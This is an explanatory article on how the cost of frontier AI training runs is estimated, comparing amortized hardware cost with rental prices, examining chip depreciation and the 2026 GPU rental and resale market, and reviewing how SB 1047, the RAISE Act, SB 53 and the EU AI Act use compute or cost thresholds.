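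The newer figures aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. For Grok 4, Epoch AI used the rate of hardware improvement to estimate how long the chips would take to lose their value, and charged the run for its share of that period. Without electricity, the charge is about $1.80 per chip-hour, compared with $0.64 in the GPT-4 example. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so the charge per unit of peak speed barely fell in three years, whereas a steady 28 percent annual decline would have cut it by more than 60 percent. Part of the rise since GPT-4 may therefore come from the change in method. Pricing Grok 4's hours at rental rates also gives $490 million, although rental estimates in the original study were about twice the amortized ones. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), also from Epoch AI, skips depreciation and prices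 every run at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour.

The trend also describes the most expensive runs, and strong models can cost far less. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 but used less computation for its successor, GPT-5. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic indicated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. That is about the same as GPT-4 two years earlier, although it is unclear from Anthropic's comments which kind of cost it meant.

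### The missing return on capital

The hardware formula leaves out the return on capital. In the GPT-4 example, the chips are worth about $435 million when training starts, and the run uses them for 97 days. At 10 percent a year, the forgone return is about $11 million, which raises the hardware cost by 30 percent. A 5 percent return would raise it by 15 percent, and a 20 percent return by 57 percent.

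Cottier and colleagues leave out financing, which they define as the interest on a loan to buy the hardware. But using a company's own funds also has a cost, so the omission affects the estimate for every model in the study, including those from companies with no debt.

### Buildings, upkeep and idle hours

The researchers also acknowledge leaving out the data center itself, apart from its servers and network, along with its staff and maintenance. Epoch AI's later analysis, *The finances of AI*, reports that servers account for 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data center, which takes $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the network costs as much relative to the servers as in the 2024 paper, it accounts for another 14 percent, and electricity for several percent more. That leaves around 20 percent for everything the method omits, so including it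 would add about a quarter to the cost of a run.

Idle time is harder to judge. The formula counts only the hours the run uses, but a cluster that is idle a fifth of the time costs 25 percent more per working hour. According to Denain and Wu, final runs keep chips busier than research does, since experiments involve failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. Much of the idle time therefore belongs to the cost of experiments. But the run also requires the cluster, so some share of the gaps before and after it should count toward its cost.

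Together, a 10 percent return, a fifth of the hours idle, and a quarter more for buildings and upkeep would raise GPT-4's cost from $40 million to about $80 million. That increase is roughly equal to the gap between the amortized and rental estimates.

The amortized estimate was too low in both cases where the researchers could compare it with reported costs. Meta reported that training its OPT-175B model took 793.5 hours at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, while the amortized estimate was $700,000. For BLOOM, an open model from a large research collaboration, the researchers assigned 37 percent of a €3 million grant to the final run, based on its share of the project's energy use. This gives $1.2 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $800,000 to $900,000. Two small models are weak evidence, and the BLOOM comparison involves a good deal of guesswork.

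### A steady fall in value

Using a long-run trend for the loss of value has the advantage of giving the expected loss and leaving out surprises. But the researchers acknowledge that hardware improves in jumps, with each new generation of chips. They also based their rate on performance at 32-bit precision, while AI developers have moved to shorter number formats, on which newer chips gain more. Including those gains would raise the estimated rate of loss.

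To test the assumption, they recalculated every cost with other rates. A rate of 0.10 orders of magnitude a year lowered costs by 15 percent on average, and a rate of 0.18 raised them by 10 percent. Even 0.30, which would halve a chip's value every year, raised them by only 30 percent. The results change fairly little because the rate has two opposing effects. When chips lose value faster, the run uses up a larger share of a chip's value, but the chip is also worth less when the run begins.

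That cancellation holds only if the same rate applies before and during the run. The paper's price data cast some doubt on that assumption. The A100 sold for $15,000 in 2020 and $12,500 in 2022, a fall of 17 percent, while the assumed rate implies a fall of nearly half. If OpenAI's chips were still worth what the 2022 price implies, GPT-4's hardware cost would be almost 50 percent higher. But these are prices for new chips, and used ones would have been cheaper, so separate evidence is needed to show how fast AI chips lose value.

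The researchers left chip failures out of their estimate because they concluded that failures matter little beside obsolescence. That conclusion depends on their other point, that Nvidia repairs or replaces defective chips under warranty. During the training of BLOOM on 384 A100s, one or two chips failed each week. The researchers calculate that if every failure had destroyed a chip, the average chip would have lasted 3.7 years. That means losing about 27 percent of the chips each year, which is as large as the assumed loss from obsolescence. An owner without a warranty, such as a group that bought its chips through smugglers, might face a much higher cost.

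### Level and growth

Most of these problems change the level of the estimates much more than their growth. If the missing return adds 30 percent to the cost of every run from 2016 to 2023, all the estimates rise but the growth rate stays the same. An omission affects the growth rate only if its percentage effect changes over time. If the return that investors required on AI hardware had climbed from 5 to 15 percent over those years, the growth rate would rise from 2.4 to about 2.5, well inside the published interval. When the researchers changed the assumed dates of purchase and training, their cost estimates moved by between −4 and +10 percent and the growth rate did not change.

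The pricing of Google's chips matters more. Excluding the models that Google trained on TPUs leaves 22 models and raises growth to 3.0-fold a year. Part of the reason may be that the method gives every TPU generation nearly the same price, around $5,000, while the price of Nvidia's chips in the data rose from $5,000 for the K80 in 2014 to $15,000 for the A100 in 2020. Later models trained on TPUs therefore look cheap compared with those trained on Nvidia's chips.

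An error in the estimated level of costs has little effect on the projected date of the first billion-dollar run. If true costs are twice the estimates and grow 2.4-fold a year, the date moves only nine months earlier.

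## How fast do AI chips lose value?

Cottier and colleagues estimated that AI chips lose 28 percent of their value a year, but they inferred this rate from how quickly new chips improved rather than observing it. Other evidence comes from company accounts, repair records, resale prices and rents, which measure different things. Only resale prices directly measure what an owner loses during a run. Rents are relevant because a buyer pays for the rent a chip will earn. Company accounts give a chip's book life, the number of years over which the company writes it off, but this is management's estimate. Repair records give failure rates, which indicate only how long a chip could keep working.

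### Book lives

Cloud companies usually write off servers in equal yearly amounts. A $40,000 chip with a six-year life counts as an expense of $6,667 every year until its value in the accounts is zero. The largest buyers now assume similar lifespans.

| Company | Book life of servers | Latest change |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Two to six years | Raised the usual life from four years to six in fiscal 2023 |
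| Alphabet | Six years | Raised it from three or four in the early 2020s |
| Meta | 5.5 years for most servers | Raised it to 5.5 years in 2025 |
| Amazon | Five to six years | Cut it from six to five for some equipment in 2025 |

The Microsoft entry comes from filings compiled by Hudson Labs, a financial research company, and the Alphabet entry from analysts at theCUBE Research. Amazon gives its range in its 2025 annual report. According to *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, also from Hudson Labs, Amazon lengthened its server lives in 2022 and again in 2024, which reduced depreciation by $3.6 billion and $3.2 billion in those years. The 2025 cut in server lives, which Amazon attributed to the pace of AI development, added $1.4 billion. Meta (2025) lengthened its server lives the same winter and expected this to reduce depreciation by $2.9 billion.

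In June 2026 Microsoft (2026) owned servers, network equipment and software that had cost $216 billion. Writing all of that off over six years would take $36 billion a year, and over three years $72 billion. The difference is more than a fifth of Microsoft's pre-tax income. (Microsoft has since lengthened the book life of its data centers from 15 years to 25, as PYMNTS reported in *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026), but that change covers the buildings, not the chips.)

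Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against the US housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the big cloud companies depreciate their chips over far too many years. According to The National Law Review, he estimates that they would report over $176 billion less in earnings for 2026 to 2028 if they used the two-to-three-year replacement cycle he considers realistic. Nvidia replied that its customers use four to six years because the chips stay useful that long.

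In *Hyperscaler depreciation*, Cooper (2026) doubts that the long lives are evidence of manipulation. A book life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, so two companies can reasonably choose different lives for the same chip. A company that plans to sell its chips early should also subtract the expected sale price before it spreads the cost. If a $40,000 chip still sells for $15,200 after three years, the yearly charge is about $8,300, only a quarter more than under the six-year schedule. A company that sets too long a life eventually has to record the remaining cost as a charge. Amazon took about $920 million in charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

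Burry and Cooper are arguing about whether reported profits are right, which is a separate question from a chip's resale price. Rajgopal (2026) points out in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* that accounting depreciation spreads the purchase price over time and isn't meant to track the market price. The table compares how much of its original value a chip keeps under two book lives and under the 28 percent assumption.

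| Age in years | Three-year book life | Six-year book life | 28% loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 83% | 72% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 52% |
| 3 | 0% | 50% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 33% | 28% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 20% |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 14% |

If the 28 percent figure is right, the six-year schedule writes off a chip's value too slowly at first and too quickly later. Zeoli (2026) similarly argues in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that a chip earns much more of its income early than any big cloud company's schedule reflects. For a run in the middle of a chip's life, the two approaches give nearly the same cost. Charging the GPT-4 example one-sixth of the purchase price per year gives a hardware cost of $34 million, compared with $37 million under Cottier and colleagues' method. Assuming a three-year life instead gives $68 million.

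### Failures

Repair records don't support the common belief that data center chips burn out. *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* (Sayers, 2026) makes this claim, putting their life at one to three years because of constant use, heat and a lack of maintenance.

The most widely quoted failure rate for AI chips, 9 percent a year, comes from Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. The run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and faulty chips or their memory caused 220 of the stoppages, a pace of about nine a year for every hundred chips. But Meta was counting interruptions, not permanent failures, and as Zeoli explains, operators can fix most memory errors by switching to spare memory and restarting.

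Zeoli uses replacement records from Delta, a cluster at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications. Its operators replaced 0.36 percent of their A100s and 0.82 percent of their H100s a year. The H100 rate is imprecise because it rests on only two replacements, but even five times as many would come to about 4 percent a year. The earlier calculation from BLOOM's training, which assumed that every failure destroys a chip, gave 27 percent. A group that bought smuggled chips without a warranty would therefore probably lose far fewer than that calculation implies.

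Cloud companies have retired Nvidia's K80, P100 and V100 chips seven to nine years after launch, and according to Zeoli none were retired because they had stopped working. Since the chips wear out so little, nearly all of their loss of value must come from obsolescence. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) shows that trained models also lose value through obsolescence, and far faster than chips do.

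### Is an old chip worth its electricity?

A working chip can still be worthless if running it costs more than it earns. In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar argues that this threatens the long lifespans companies assume in their accounts. Nvidia argues that old chips move from training to inference (running finished models for users), and then to less demanding work. Kshirsagar replies that there are too few buyers for used chips to absorb what Nvidia sells each year. A new generation arrives every 12 to 18 months, and a glut can disrupt resale, much as Tesla's price cuts on new cars sent the value of used ones down 25 to 30 percent a year. He adds that buyers of used chips need power, cooling and expertise, so the likely buyers are mostly the same companies that want to sell.

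His point about power depends on whether a site has any to spare. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 implies about 1.26 kilowatt-hours per H100-hour, which would cost 10 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Kshirsagar describes rents as little more than operating costs, but gives an H100 rent of $2.10 an hour for December 2025. Electricity was about a twentieth of that rent, and even total running costs of 50 cents an hour would be less than a quarter. If the site has spare power, the owner would therefore earn more by keeping the chip on than by turning it off.

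If the site has no spare power, an old chip takes up electricity that a newer one could use. Suppose a new chip does three times the work of an H100 with 1.5 times the power. If customers pay the same price for the same work, the new chip rents for $6.30 an hour, while the 1.5 H100s it displaces earn $3.15. Replacing them pays only if the user cost of the new chip, including its share of the server and network, is below the $3.15 difference. With a 10 percent return and a 27.5 percent yearly fall in value, the chip and its share of that equipment can cost up to about $81,000. A new chip can therefore replace a working old one, but only if it is cheap or much more efficient.

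Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200 does about twice as much pre-training work as the H100, according to Nvidia benchmark results summarized in Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026). That is a much smaller gain than in an index Kshirsagar cites, which lists Blackwell chips as about 25 times as efficient as the H100. In inference, another Blackwell system reached up to 3.4 times the speed per chip of one built on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory.

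There is also evidence that old chips are reused for other work. According to Barkr, A100s trained frontier models in 2021 and 2022, moved to inference in 2023 and 2024, and now handle lower-priority jobs. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* adds that a fully busy A100 can be cheaper for large batches of work than a new B200 that is often idle. But this reuse would decline if specialized chips, such as those Google and Amazon design, took over inference.

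How fast AI chips lose value depends on whether chips or electricity are scarcer. Owners keep their old chips when new ones are hard to get, but if chips are plentiful and power is short, they retire the old ones first.

### What happened in 2026

H100 rents rose in late 2025 and early 2026, although most people in the industry had expected them to keep falling as Blackwell chips arrived. Rents had peaked near $8 an hour in early 2024 and dropped by more than half before the rise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose 38 percent, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Some customers renewed contracts at the same rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier, and some signed for another four years. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open models. Memory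 prices also jumped, and server makers raised prices by even more, which led some operators to delay or drop new clusters.

Used chips became more expensive too. Barkr's resale index, which starts at 100 in July 2024, reached a record 118.2 in March 2026 after rising 7.65 percent that month. Barkr collects listings and sales and estimates a separate price level for each chip model, so the index shows how the price of the same model changes over time. It does not measure the price of computation, which falls as better chips come out, but it is close to the measure needed to calculate amortized cost. If each model had lost 28 percent of its value a year, the index would have been about 58 in March 2026.

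The prices of individual models show the same pattern. H100s were reselling for $25,000 to $30,000, down from a peak above $40,000 in late 2023, and A100s for $10,000 to $15,000. The A100 cost $15,000 in 2020, so a steady 28 percent annual loss would have left it at roughly $2,400. The comparison is rough because Nvidia sold A100s with 40 and with 80 gigabytes of memory, but no plausible price difference between the versions would explain a gap that large. A newcomer buying 25,000 used A100s, enough for a run of GPT-4's size, would have paid at least $250 million, instead of about $60 million if prices had fallen 28 percent a year.

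These companies have an interest in the market they describe. Barkr sells valuations to lenders that accept chips as collateral, and it presents chips as an asset with predictable depreciation. SemiAnalysis sells price data and arranges rentals. Ornn Compute blames obsolescence for most of the loss in value and sells products that protect owners against it. Their figures could still be accurate, and the rise in rents at least comes from a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers. But nobody without a stake in the market has published comparable data on used chips.

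The resale market is also small and unusual. Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026) explains that owners rarely move an installed rack of servers, and that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out AI chips, bar them from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. When a customer's contract ends, the owner rents the chips out again at a new price instead of selling them. Barkr says that many of the Blackwell chips on the used market came from canceled orders, that an installed server with secure power is worth more than an identical one in a warehouse, and that export controls have removed Chinese buyers from the legal market. A large owner that had to sell everything at once could get much less than the index implies.

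The increases may not last either. SemiAnalysis expects further rises but is watching how many new Blackwell clusters open, whether shortages of memory and advanced chips continue, and whether AI companies' revenue keeps growing. Barkr warns lenders to prepare for algorithms that need much less computation. Kshirsagar was wrong about where rents were heading in the short run, but his argument about a glut is untested because there hasn't been one.

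### Who gains from a shortage

During a shortage, owners and renters face very different costs for the same run. Barkr's index rose 12 percent between December 2025 and March 2026, so a chip worth $25,000 in December would have been worth about $28,000 in March. Over those months the owner gave up about $600 that the money could have earned elsewhere. In hindsight, three months of use left the owner about $2,400 better off before running costs. A developer that needed 100 million H100-hours on one-year contracts would have paid $170 million at October's price and $235 million at March's.

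The owner's gain was unexpected, and it doesn't make the next run cheap. An owner who starts a run in March ties up a chip that could be sold for $28,000. If the chip still sells for $28,000 a year later, using it costs $0.29 an hour, including a 10 percent annual return on the money tied up. If the shortage ends and the price halves, using the chip costs $1.74 an hour.

Rents and resale prices together give a rough idea of which outcome the market was expecting. An H100 priced at $27,500 comes to about $55,500 with its share of the server and network, using the mark-ups of Cottier and colleagues, or $42,800 using the lower ones they also mention. A rent of $2.35 an hour, less 50 cents in running costs, brings in $16,200 a year. That gives the owner a 10 percent return if the equipment loses 19 percent of its value over the year at the higher cost, or 28 percent at the lower one. With running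 costs of $1 an hour, the figures are 11 and 18 percent. The calculation combines two companies' data and assumes that used servers and networks hold their value as well as the chips do. Still, it suggests that people who paid these prices in March expected chips to lose value again, at a rate near or somewhat below the 28 percent assumption.

### One run at three rates

The table shows the hardware cost of the GPT-4 example if chips lose 15, 28 or 45 percent of their value each year. As before, the run takes 58 million A100-hours and the cluster cost $30,600 per chip. Electricity would add $3 million in every case.

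| Yearly loss of value | Cluster 1.75 years old | The same, with a 10% return on capital | New cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $25 million | $39 million | $33 million |
| 28% | $37 million | $48 million | $65 million |
| 45% | $43 million | $49 million | $121 million |

When chips depreciate faster, they lose a larger share of their value each year, but an older cluster is also worth less by the time the run starts. These effects partly cancel, so tripling the depreciation rate raises the cost of a run on the older cluster by only about 70 percent. Above about 44 percent a year, faster depreciation would make this run cheaper. Counting the return on capital further narrows the cost gap between slow and fast depreciation, because an owner whose chips keep their value has more money tied up in them. On a new cluster nothing offsets the faster rate, and the cost nearly quadruples.

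The offset also disappears when an analyst knows the chips' starting value instead of inferring it. If the 1.75-year-old cluster is worth $17,400 per chip whatever the rate, the three costs are $19 million, $37 million and $69 million. Analysts increasingly know the starting value in 2026, now that resale prices for the H100 and A100 are available.

All of this assumes that chips lose value steadily. Barkr instead describes chips losing 30 to 40 percent of their list price in the first year, then holding their value for two to four years, apart from drops when a new generation arrives. If the GPT-4 cluster had lost 35 percent in its first year and nothing later, the hardware cost of the run would have been zero, or about $13 million with a 10 percent return. The same run on a new cluster would have cost about $87 million. Under that pattern, a developer that trains on the newest chips pays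 for most of the depreciation, and the next user pays less.

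## What does a run cost at rental prices, and why do some laws use them?

A developer that rents its chips doesn't have to work out how fast they lose value. The owner has already made a guess and built it into the rent, so the formula is short:

rental cost = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

Several laws begin to apply to training runs at 10^26 FLOP. A run of that size needs 83 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, at one-third utilization. At $2.74 an hour, the level of one price index in mid-October 2026, the rent is $228 million. At $11.06, which Google was listing for the same chip in July, it is $922 million, so the estimate depends heavily on the choice of price.

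### Which price?

Cloud companies rent out chips on several terms. On-demand customers pay by the hour and can stop at any time. Interruptible capacity usually costs less, but the provider can take the chips back at short notice, which is a serious drawback for a run that needs thousands of chips at once. Contract customers commit to months or years in return for a lower price, and often pay about a quarter of the total up front.

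Renting on a one-year contract is much cheaper than renting on demand. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* reports that in October 2025 the middle half of on-demand H100 prices ran from $2.20 to $3.00 an hour, and the middle half of one-year contract prices from $1.45 to $1.95. The same price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, so a developer looking for a large cluster in those months could have found prices on many websites but no chips available to rent.

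The provider affects the price even more. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026) found H100s for as little as $1.38 an hour on small clouds and marketplaces, and for as much as $12.29 on the largest providers' on-demand lists, though the chips are functionally the same. Part of the difference pays for security, support and reliability, but big customers seldom pay the list price.

Analysts have to choose one of these prices to estimate what a training run costs. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud providers for quotes and found that prices were negotiable and could be far below the published ones. They therefore used the list price for a three-year commitment, because they thought it was closest to what a developer would be offered even for a shorter one. For each model, they used the price from the cloud its developer most likely used, such as Microsoft's for OpenAI, on the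 date closest to when the developer would have arranged the hardware.

The table gives the rent for the 10^26 FLOP run at six H100 prices.

| Price per H100-hour | What it is | Rent for the run |
|---|---|---|
| $1.38 | Cheapest small provider, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $115 million |
| $1.70 | One-year contract, October 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | $142 million |
| $2.35 | One-year contract, March 2026 (SemiAnalysis) | $196 million |
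| $2.74 | Completed rentals, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $228 million |
| $3.53 | Median advertised price, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $294 million |
| $11.06 | Google's on-demand list price, July 2026 (IntuitionLabs) | $922 million |

Neither the lowest nor the highest price is realistic for a run this size. A marketplace that offers a few H100s at $1.38 can't supply 50,000 of them on one network, and a customer who wants 50,000 will pay less than Google's list price. The highest realistic price is still about twice the lowest.

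### Why the indexes disagree

The two October figures come from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The lower one is an index of completed rentals at neoclouds, which are smaller cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. It gives more weight to large rentals and reduces the effect of outliers. The higher one is the midpoint of 36 advertised on-demand rates from 34 providers, counted equally regardless of the provider's size. EconoTimes warns against comparing the two directly. The index is the better guide to the cost of a training run because it reflects what customers paid and gives large rentals more weight, though it leaves out the biggest clouds.

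SemiAnalysis's composite index combines prices from clouds of every size and gives the largest ones the most weight. It caps each step to exclude implausible jumps and absorbs new survey results gradually, which may make it too stable. Between October 2025 and March 2026, the composite fell from $2.84 to $2.80 despite a shortage, while the company's own figure for one-year contracts rose 38 percent.

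Indexes also differ in how quickly they move. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported in September that Ornn Compute's H100 price rose 22 percent in a single month, from $2.69 to $3.28. Starting the 10^26 FLOP run a month later would have added $49 million to the rent.

Sources disagree more about the newer B200. Ornn's price was $2.31 an hour in early March 2026 and $4.95 in late April, according to the venture investor Tunguz. It had reached $6.75 by early September and $8.92 by December, the latter according to the Chinese financial site 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). SemiAnalysis listed the B200 at only $3.68 in its April table and has recorded a much smaller rise since. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an even higher price than Ornn's, $9.52 on November 28.

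Another data company, Silicon Data, found that B200 spot prices rose 28 percent between May and November, while prices for 12-month contracts rose 22 percent and those for 24-month contracts rose 14 percent, as 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* (2026) reported. Prices rose less for longer contracts, which suggests that the people signing them expect some of the increase to be temporary. A spot index therefore overstates how much rents have risen for a developer that books its cluster a year or two ahead.

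On December 1, 2026, S&P Global's Platts unit, which publishes reference prices for oil and gas, began to publish 16 daily prices for computing, according to 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*. They cover on-demand and interruptible rental of four Nvidia chips, priced both per chip-hour and per million tokens of output. It is not yet clear whether cloud companies and traders will adopt them as a common benchmark. None is a price for a one-year or three-year contract, which a developer planning a large run would most want to know.

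### Why rent exceeds the owner's cost

Rental estimates are on average twice the amortized ones, partly because rent includes profit and partly because the amortized method leaves out some costs. Comparing one machine's costs with its rent helps show how much of the gap comes from each.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026), by three Bank of Italy economists, gives the costs of both owning and renting a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the GB200 NVL72. The rack costs about $3 million, and land, building, electrical systems, cooling and other items bring the total to $4.5 million. Running it costs about $190,000 a year, of which $105,000 is electricity. In October 2025 Amazon, CoreWeave and Oracle listed equivalent racks for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year. Even at the lowest of these prices, a year of on-demand rent is $1.9 million more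 than the cost of buying and housing the rack and running it for a year.

The paper concludes that a data center pays for itself in about a year. That is too optimistic for most owners, because it assumes that every chip earns the list price every hour. The paper's own list of omissions includes overheads, software for managing rentals, idle time, failed chips, and discounts on long contracts.

Their cost figures are more useful than the payback time, because a reader can use them to calculate the owner's break-even rent item by item. The table assumes that the rack loses 27.5 percent of its value in the year, that the building and its equipment lose 5 percent, and that the owner wants a 10 percent return on the whole $4.5 million.

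| Item | Per rack per year | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Rack's loss of value | $825,000 | $1.31 |
| Electricity | $105,000 | $0.17 |
| Other running costs | $85,000 | $0.13 |
| Building's loss of value | $75,000 | $0.12 |
| Return on capital | $450,000 | $0.71 |
| Total, if always busy | $1,540,000 | $2.44 |
| Total, if idle a fifth of the time | | $3.05 |

The amortized method of Cottier and colleagues counts only the first two items, which come to about $1.50 an hour. The break-even rent is about twice that, so the average gap in their study doesn't show that cloud companies were overcharging.

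The return on capital is the item most likely to differ between owners. In *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) write that nearly all of CoreWeave's existing debt carries about 7 percent interest, because customers with top credit ratings back it, while buyers of its newer bonds want 15 to 16 percent. Raising the return from 7 to 15 percent increases the break-even rent of the always-busy rack from $2.23 to $2.80. A cloud company with a weak balance sheet therefore has to charge about a quarter more than a strong one for the same chip, or accept a lower profit.

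Profit and scarcity account for the rest of the rent, and they vary widely. In early March 2026, Ornn's B200 price of $2.31 was below the table's break-even rent even for a rack that never stood idle. By December, at $8.92, it was almost three times the break-even rent with idle time included. The comparison is approximate, because a B200 in an ordinary server isn't quite the same product as one in a 72-chip rack, and hardware prices rose during the year. At December's rent, cloud companies recover the price of their chips in about nine months, according to 中财网. Using the rack's figures, recovering the whole $4.5 million would take about ten months at December's rent and three and a half years at March's.

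The twofold ratio is therefore an average over the years that Cottier and colleagues studied, and it isn't a reliable way to convert between rental and amortized costs today. For the same rack, rent was about one and a half times the amortized cost in March 2026 and about six times in December.

The December level probably won't last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) notes that chip rents and the prices AI companies charge for tokens moved in opposite directions during the year, which squeezes companies that rent chips to sell tokens. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that SpaceX has already cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour and that Anthropic has handed chips back. In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, brokers say some startups may have committed to more servers than they can use.

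### Is rent the real cost for an owner?

Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized estimate for frontier models because most frontier developers either own their chips or have private deals below public rental prices. On this view, those prices overstate what a run costs these developers.

The argument for using rental prices is opportunity cost. An owner that could rent out a chip for $8.92 an hour gives up that income by training on it, however much value the chip loses. Developers do sublet spare servers, but a company that put 100,000 chips on the market at once would push the price down, and it would spend some of the rent on finding and serving customers. For a large owner in a shortage, the true cost of a run is therefore between the amortized figure and the market rent. In a normal market the two figures are closer, so the choice between them matters less.

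Neither the rental estimates nor the amortized ones were consistently closer to the reported costs of OPT-175B and BLOOM. The rental estimate was closer for OPT-175B, though 25 percent too low. For BLOOM, the amortized estimate was closer, and the rental estimate was about two-thirds too high.

The choice of measure makes little difference to the estimated growth in costs. The cost of frontier runs rose 2.5-fold a year from 2016 at rental prices and 2.4-fold a year on the amortized measure, and the difference isn't statistically significant.

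### Why lawmakers chose rents

A law that applies only to the most powerful models has to define them, and a developer needs to know before it starts training whether it will be covered. Market rents suit this purpose in several ways. They are at least partly public. They give the same answer for a developer that owns its chips and one that rents them, so nobody can escape by buying a cluster and writing it off over six years. And they don't require a guess about what the chips will later sell for. Rents even cover Google's TPUs, which had a rental price for years before they had a sale price. (Google Cloud began to book revenue from selling TPU systems only in the second quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes.)

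California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, was the best-known attempt to use rental prices in a law. It would have applied to a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP if the computation cost more than $100 million at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. The developer would have had to make a reasonable assessment of that price. The bill would also have applied to a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million, priced the same way. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the FLOP figures, but the $100 million would have changed only with inflation.

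The bill would also have used rental cost to cap fines for the most serious violations, at 10 percent of the rental value of the training computation for a first offense and 30 percent after that.

The bill did not specify which chips, providers, or contract lengths to average over. The 10^26 FLOP run on H100s would have been covered in 2026 regardless, since it costs more than $100 million at every price in the table, but the choice of price would have affected the fine. Ten percent of the rental value is $11.5 million at the lowest price and $92 million at Google's list price, and lawyers on each side could have cited a published source for their figure.

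Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was to regulating models by size and cost at all, which a more precise definition of cloud prices would not have resolved. He argued that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous, and that a law aimed at the most expensive ones might give the public a false sense of security.

### What the current laws count

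New York's legislature used the same idea in the RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a computing cost above $100 million based on average published US cloud prices when training began. "Published" suggests list prices, which are higher than what customers pay. The act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on such models. A separate clause covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, with a threshold of $5 million.

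Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended act drops that definition and follows California's SB 53, which Newsom had signed that September, a year after his veto. SB 53 has two tests, based on training compute and revenue rather than the price of computing. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by its developer. Developers of these models have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, if they and their affiliates have combined annual revenue above $500 million.

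The EU's AI Act relies mainly on FLOP, with a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, though the provider can try to rebut this. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, and may consider estimated training cost as one proxy for the amount of computation when it does. Revenue matters only for fines, which can reach 3 percent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

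| Law | Cost of computing | FLOP | Revenue | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Over $100 million at average cloud prices | Over 10^26 | Not used | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| RAISE Act as passed (New York) | Over $100 million at published cloud prices | Over 10^26 | Not used | Amended before it took effect |
| RAISE Act as amended | Not used | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Starts on January 1, 2027 |
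| SB 53 (California) | Not used | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Possible stand-in for FLOP | Over 10^25 | Only for fines | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

Two prominent bills used rental prices, but none of the laws in the table that are in force or about to take effect has a rental-cost threshold.

### A line that moves with the market

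Under a rental-price threshold, the 2026 chip shortage would have changed which runs the law covered. At 50 percent utilization instead of one third, a run of slightly more than 10^26 FLOP takes about 56 million H100-hours. Renting them at the one-year contract price of October 2025 costs $94 million, which leaves the run outside SB 1047. At the March 2026 price, the rent is $131 million and the run is covered. The same model would have become covered because investors and customers were competing harder for chips, even though it was no more dangerous.

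The FLOP requirement in both bills limited this effect, because higher rents could not bring in a run below 10^26 FLOP. At one-third utilization, $100 million paid for 7 × 10^25 FLOP on H100s in October 2025, 5 × 10^25 in March 2026, and 3.4 × 10^25 at the advertised prices of October 2026. A law with only a dollar threshold would therefore have come to cover runs about half as large within a year, without any vote.

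Over a longer period, rents are likely to fall. If the rent for a given amount of computation falls 28 percent a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assume chips lose value, the 10^26 FLOP run that cost $228 million in October 2026 will cost less than $100 million by the spring of 2029. The dollar test would then exempt the run, even though it would use as much computation as before.

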